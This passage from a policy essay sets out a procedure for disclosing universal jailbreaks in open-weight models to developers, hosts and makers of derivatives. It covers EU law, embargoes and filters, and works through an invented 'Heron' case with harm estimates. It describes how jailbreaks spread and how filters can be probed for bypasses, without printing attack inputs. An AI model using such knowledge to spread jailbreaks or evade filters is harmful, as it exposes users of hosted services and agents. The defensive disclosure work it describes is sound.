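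Longpre and colleagues limit the risk of theft by not storing FLARE-AI's reports centrally. A clearinghouse that graded jailbreaks and hosted shared collections for training filters would have to store reports centrally. It could keep the attack inputs from most recipients and test models on their behalf, but a break-in at the clearinghouse would expose everything. If the labs funded it, it might also be reluctant to criticise them.

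CNAS proposes that two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and variants of it, and test them on models across the industry. They would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The government can act on its findings in ways a private organisation can't, and it has access to classified information about who might use a jailbreak.

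An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities across government agencies. Anthropic has promised to take part in it and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It isn't clear that a jailbreak counts as a software vulnerability, so the clearinghouse might not accept a report of one in Qwen.

The main objection is that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this and recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports to regulators. A report from Amazon's researchers led to the shutdown of Fable 5, which gives companies reason to worry. The counterargument is that the shutdown happened partly because there was no established process, and that officials with a reliable test of severity might have asked for a new filter instead.

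A second objection, specific to open-weight models, is that many of the most popular ones are Chinese, and the NSA does intelligence work as well as defense. Alibaba might reasonably suspect it of keeping a good jailbreak to use against agents that run on Qwen. American companies have the same worry about China's rule that firms must report vulnerabilities to the ministry. A finder who wants developers in both countries to act on a warning may do better with CERT/CC, which has already received a reply from DeepSeek, although the US government sponsors its notices too.

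CNAS's list of possible responses also fits closed models better. It includes patching the model, checking users' identities and cutting off public access, none of which works on a downloaded copy. But CNAS also suggests strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target. If a jailbreak made a widely copied model much better at breaking into hospitals' computers, for example, the government could help hospitals defend themselves without finding any derivatives.

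### Does EU law require a warning?

Two European laws might oblige a company to tell people downstream about a jailbreak. One, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, including software. Longpre and colleagues note that it requires manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure. Its reporting duties were due to start in September 2026 and most of its other requirements in December 2027.

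The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. As with the Chinese reporting rule, attacks on agents fit this definition more easily than jailbreaks that only get a chatbot to answer its own user. But EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to people other than the system's users, so a lawyer could argue that both count.

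Manufacturers have to inform affected users when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Exploitation here means that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission, so people who jailbreak a model on their own computers don't count. The duty would therefore apply mainly to attacks on other people's hosted models and agents, and only after those attacks had started, so reporting an unused jailbreak doesn't trigger it.

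The Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to tell whoever makes or maintains that component. If a company sold an app containing a Qwen derivative and discovered that the jailbreak worked on it, the company could have to tell the derivative's maker. That information would go upstream, but the problem here is mostly how to get it downstream.

The Act does not cover many makers of derivatives, because it exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also defines software as computer code, so a file of weights on its own may not count, though an app that includes the weights clearly does.

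The EU's AI Act separately requires reports to the authorities after serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. Someone who has found a jailbreak before anyone used it has no incident to report, and an authority that receives a report doesn't have to pass it to every maker of a related model.

Another part of the AI Act comes closer to what a finder would want, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. A known universal jailbreak is arguably a limitation, but the Act doesn't require developers to send an alert when they learn of one. It also exempts free and open-source models from the documentation requirement unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". So if the developer of a smaller open-weight model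 learns that a jailbreak works on thousands of derivatives, this part of the Act doesn't require the developer to tell any of their makers.

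## A disclosure procedure for open-weight models, with a worked case

No law or reporting channel reliably gets a jailbreak report to the hosts and makers of derivatives, so the finder has to decide whom to tell. The obvious choices are to tell every known maker, tell only the upstream developer, tell the developer and the largest hosts, publish at once, or keep the jailbreak secret permanently.

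### Five policies

Telling every maker is the fairest option. CERT/CC thinks all affected companies should get as much information as possible, as soon as possible. It has also given warnings on this scale. In one case it identified more than 23,000 affected apps and coordinated with thousands of companies. But a message about a jailbreak may contain a working attack on every derivative, and with thousands of recipients, somebody will almost certainly leak it. At worst, the leak comes on the first day, before the hosts have a filter and before most makers have opened the message.

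Telling only the upstream developer keeps the secret much safer, and the developer knows the model best. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* accepts this restriction in simple cases, such as when a company is in direct contact with the companies downstream and can coordinate their response. Alibaba can hardly be in direct contact with the makers of 170,000 Qwen derivatives. The likely failure is that the developer fixes its next release and tells nobody, so hosts and makers learn about the jailbreak when attackers do. Some developers may not receive the report at all. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

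If the finder tells the developer and the main hosts, a handful of people can protect most users. The developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, coordinated with hosts in 2025 after Lachlan Davidson found a flaw that let attackers run code on other people's servers without logging in. According to React (2025), Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November. The developers had a fix on 1 December, began working with hosting companies that day, and published on 3 December. By then several hosts were running temporary filters, though React told users not to rely on them. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson credits this early coordination with helping vulnerable users from the moment of publication.

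Early notice didn't help everyone. Netlify, a host that had early notice, says attackers reverse-engineered the fix within 24 hours of its release. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that by mid-December investigators had confirmed attacks on more than 60 organisations, and nearly 200 working exploits were public. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short time, causing several incidents at once. When this policy fails, the people left exposed are those without early notice, who learn of the flaw no sooner than the attackers.

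Publishing at once treats everyone equally and needs no contact list. It makes sense when attackers already have the jailbreak, or when so many people would have to know that a leak is certain. In cases that complicated, CERT/CC writes, "you might as well go public". But publishing at once risks giving a working attack to people who could never have found it, while every host is still unprotected.

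Keeping the jailbreak secret permanently is easier to defend for open weights than for ordinary software, because most copies will never get a fix and a published jailbreak could keep working for years. But if somebody else finds it, no host will have a filter for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. With so many available, an attacker may well find the same one or another that is equally effective.

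### Warning people without sending the jailbreak

Much of the danger in telling people comes from the attack inputs themselves, and a finder can warn many recipients without including them.

A filter lets a recipient block the jailbreak without reading it. The finder or a coordinator trains a small model on the attack inputs, and the recipient runs it on incoming requests. But anyone with a copy of the filter can try millions of texts on it and keep the ones it flags, which probably resemble the jailbreak. They can also search for variants it misses. Vercel, which maintains a web framework built on React, offered $50,000 for each new way around its filter for the React flaw and paid $1 million for 20 of them, CyberScoop reports. A coordinator would reveal less by keeping the filter on its own servers and reporting only whether it flags each request, but the coordinator would see every user's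 requests, which many companies wouldn't allow.

A coordinator could also test the maker's model and report only how often the jailbreak worked. The model would have to run on the coordinator's machines, because inputs sent to the maker's service would end up in the maker's logs. If the derivative is public, the coordinator can download the weights and start without asking. A dishonest maker could learn more than the success rate by submitting several versions of a model, each trained to resist a different kind of attack, and seeing which scored best. The coordinator should therefore limit how many tests each maker gets.

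Such testing has a precedent among the largest developers. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the UK institute's voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Extending the testing to thousands of small makers would take a lot of computing.

A written description takes much less work. CNCF's *Notice of Embargo*, a template from a foundation that supports cloud software, limits the description of the flaw to two or three sentences, with just enough detail for a quick judgement, followed by the affected versions and the severity. It goes only to subscribers who have already agreed to the project's embargo rules. For a jailbreak, the description could give the models affected, the kinds of request it works for, its success rate, and whether it works on agents. It should leave out how the jailbreak works, since a hint was enough for Chainguard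 to find the PHP flaw in a night. A maker can't test a model with a description alone, so the notice should also include instructions for getting a test.

All of this still requires a list of people to contact. Makers could add themselves by subscribing to alerts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes coordination centres that would tag each report and send it to whoever follows the tag. For example, Meta might follow "Llama 3.3", and a government agency might follow "Impacts: Cybersecurity". A hobbyist who has fine-tuned Llama 3.3 could follow that first tag too. Hugging Face could subscribe makers automatically, using the base-model tags on their pages. That would miss models with no recorded parent, as well as private copies whose owners hadn't signed up.

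Attackers can subscribe as easily as anyone else, so an alert should contain only what the finder is ready to make public. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has tried alerts of this kind. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the name of the company or project it had told, the affected product, the date of the report and the 90-day deadline. The aim was to alert downstream companies, which often take a long time to pass on a fix after the upstream company has one. Willis says the team will withhold anything that would materially help someone find the flaw.

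This is probably safe for most jailbreaks, but riskier if the alert singles out one little-studied model, because attackers then know which model to focus on.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Measure the scope. The finder runs the attack inputs on the base model, on popular derivatives of each kind, on several unrelated models and on the leading closed ones. A separate test should establish whether a stranger could use the jailbreak to take over somebody else's agent.
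2. Decide whether secrecy protects anyone. If the model is small, versions without refusals are easy to get, and the jailbreak works on neither agents nor closed models, the finder can go straight to publication.
3. Choose the recipients. Under the break-even rule, this usually means starting with a large host. CERT/CC recommends agreeing on an embargo with a small group early and adding others later. Nobody should see the report before accepting the embargo.
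4. Choose what to send. Hosts that build their own filters need at least some of the attack inputs. Smaller hosts can take a finished filter, and makers of derivatives can get a description and the offer of a test.
5. Set a deadline, and agree on what would end the embargo sooner. Two weeks is a reasonable starting point for filters. It is also the longest embargo that the private lists for open-source distributors accept, as Dahlman notes.
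6. Publish in two stages. The first announcement names the affected models, gives the success rates and tells people where to get a filter or a test. The second describes the weakness in general terms and gives the full results.
7. Check uptake. The finder or coordinator repeats the attack on the hosts and the popular derivatives a week after the first announcement and again after a month.

A finder without the time or contacts for this can pass most of the work to a coordinator. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed this role for reports of dangerous AI capabilities in general.

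The third step is awkward when a recipient can't keep a secret for long. If an embargo has three weeks to run and a company always publishes within seven days, CERT/CC suggests waiting two weeks before telling that company. It would treat parties that leak to adversaries in much the same way, and it says that a duty to report flaws to a government may be another reason to distrust a company. If China's two-day reporting rule covers a jailbreak in Qwen, following this advice strictly could mean telling Alibaba near the end of the embargo. That would be a mistake if Alibaba itself serves a large share of Qwen's users, who would go unprotected in the meantime.

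In the fifth step, the embargo should end early if the jailbreak leaks, if someone else publishes it independently, or if there is proof that attackers are using it on a live service. Red Hat, a Linux company, immediately discloses an embargoed flaw to the public when it leaks, so that customers know about the risk. The PHP dispute is a good reason to define in advance what counts as proof. The embargo can also end early once enough companies have a fix. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* gives the example of waiting only for a reasonable quorum, which here would be the hosts that account for most of the use.

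Each of those hosts can switch on its filter as soon as it works, without waiting for the others, because the filter stays on the host's own servers. By contrast, jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) points out that when one company in an embargo moves early, another company's software may be left unpatched and open to attack.

The second stage of publication is harder to time than it would be for software. The React team promised more details once its fix was fully rolled out. Google Project Zero (2019) normally publishes details 30 days after users can get a fix. Both practices assume that most users will install the fix. With downloaded weights the rollout never finishes, so the finder has to pick a date, perhaps 30 days after the first announcement.

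Even then, it may be better to keep the exact inputs secret, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. The finder can release them once secrecy no longer protects anyone, for instance after a leak.

The last step could follow the example of Google Project Zero, which keeps a public table of whom it told about each flaw, when, and whether they have dealt with it. A table for a jailbreak could give the latest success rate on each host and popular derivative. But it shouldn't name services that are still unprotected, at least at first, because attackers would read it too.

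### An invented case

Suppose a finder has a universal jailbreak for Heron, a large open-weight model with 5,000 derivatives. The model and all the figures are invented. The figures exclude people who attack their own copies, because those people don't need a jailbreak.

- Once attackers have the jailbreak, they use it on other people's services for 60 days and then move on. If nobody does anything, there are 100 harmful uses a day.
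- Three hosts account for 80 of the 100. Each can have a filter running ten days after it hears about the jailbreak.
- Makers who respond to warnings account for 5. They need 30 days to install a filter.
- The other 15 are on services whose operators never do anything.
- The developer and the three hosts each have a 1% chance of leaking the jailbreak, and each of the 5,000 makers has a 0.1% chance. Any leak happens on the first day, and everyone hears about it.
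- If the finder never publishes the jailbreak, there is a 40% chance that an outsider will find and spread it anyway.

Publishing at once leads to 80 × 10 = 800 harmful uses on the hosts, 5 × 30 = 150 on the services of responsive makers, and 15 × 60 = 900 on the rest, for a total of 1,850. The table compares this with the other policies and with a version of the procedure in which the finder tells the developer and the hosts, waits 14 days, and then publishes a warning and a filter but never the jailbreak. The warning gives outsiders a hint, which we assume raises their chance of finding the jailbreak from 40% to 60%. They take more than a month to find it.

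| Policy | How the harm arises | Expected harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 800 + 150 + 900 | 1,850 |
| Tell only the developer, then publish | The same, if the developer passes nothing on | 1,850 |
| Tell everyone, then publish after 30 days | A leak is over 99% certain | about 1,840 |
| Tell the developer and hosts, then publish everything after 14 days | 150 + 900, and a 3.9% chance of another 800 | about 1,080 |
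| Tell nobody, ever | 40% of 1,850 | 740 |
| Tell the developer and hosts, then publish a warning without the jailbreak | A 3.9% chance of 1,850, and otherwise 60% of 900 | about 590 |

Telling the hosts first avoids most of the harm on their services. But publishing everything afterwards still does more harm than telling no one, because so many other services never get a filter. The finder does best by telling the hosts and then keeping the inputs out of the public warning.

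The ranking depends most on how much the warning helps outsiders. If it raised their chance of finding the jailbreak above 77%, telling nobody would do less harm. A careless description or an easily searched filter could do that. Silence would also do less harm if the jailbreak were so obscure that outsiders had less than about a 7% chance of finding it, even if the warning gave them no help. Such obscurity seems unlikely for a jailbreak made from simple public techniques.

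Telling all 5,000 makers looks bad mainly because of leaks. It would beat telling the hosts and then publishing everything only if each maker's chance of leaking were below about 1 in 29,000. The assumption that leaks happen on the first day is harsh, but even if they were equally likely on every day of the embargo, telling everyone would lead to about 1,430 harmful uses, still well above 1,080.

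If attackers already have the jailbreak, a 14-day embargo adds 5 × 14 = 70 harmful uses by delaying the responsive makers. It doesn't delay the hosts, who need ten days to build their filters in any case. If attackers don't have the jailbreak, the embargo prevents about 770 harmful uses. Publishing everything immediately would therefore be better than publishing everything after 14 days only if the finder were more than about 92% sure that attackers already had it.

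The case also assumes that the filters work. If they let through half of all attempts, the hosts alone would see 40 × 60 = 2,400 harmful uses in the 60 days after full publication, more than any total in the table. That would strengthen the case against publishing the exact inputs.

### Is it fair to tell the hosts first?

Telling the hosts first favours large firms. They get two weeks to protect their customers and can then advertise that they were ready on the day of disclosure, while a smaller competitor can only start preparing that day. Informal arrangements make this worse. Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, coordinated the response to the React flaw through personal contacts at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, and told CyberScoop that the industry needs a more sustainable way to coordinate.

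CERT/CC asks what criteria a finder should use to decide which service providers to notify. For a jailbreak, the criterion should be share of use. A coordinator could set the threshold before anyone finds a flaw, so that any host that meets it can register. Small hosts would still hear about the jailbreak later than large ones. Longpre and colleagues warn that machine-readable reports may also favour organisations with the resources to process them, so the public warning should come with a filter that a small host can install without specialist staff.

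Small makers of derivatives also stay exposed for longer. In the Heron case, though, telling them on the first day would hardly have helped, because the jailbreak would have leaked before they could act. They gain more if the finder leaves the jailbreak inputs out of the public warning, which gives them time to install a filter. Developers could also set up a mailing list for makers when they release a model. CERT/CC advises upstream companies to keep such channels open permanently, because people who set them up during an emergency tend to be slow and make mistakes. Users of services whose operators ignore every warning remain at risk under any of these policies.

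Researchers can get credit for a finding before they release the details. The React team named Davidson on the day it published the fix, while Davidson was still withholding the explanation from his own page to give people time to patch. Early credit matters because researchers may object that they can't get credit for a jailbreak they aren't allowed to publish, and those who feel cheated can post their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers already choose to publish on X instead of accepting indefinite secrecy.

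A finder can also prove priority with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the report. The finder publishes the code on the first day. When the report comes out, anyone can check that it produces the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the report. (If the report is very short, the finder should add some random text, or people could test guesses against the code.)

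Letting others check the claim is harder. A coordinator and a second laboratory could each run the inputs in confidence and publish their success rates, along with the scoring rules and examples of answers with the dangerous parts removed. Anyone could also submit their own model for testing. But outsiders would have to trust the testers, and couldn't find out for themselves whether the jailbreak works for a reason the finder missed. Keeping the inputs secret for years would be a loss to research, so the finder should review every few months whether secrecy still protects anyone.
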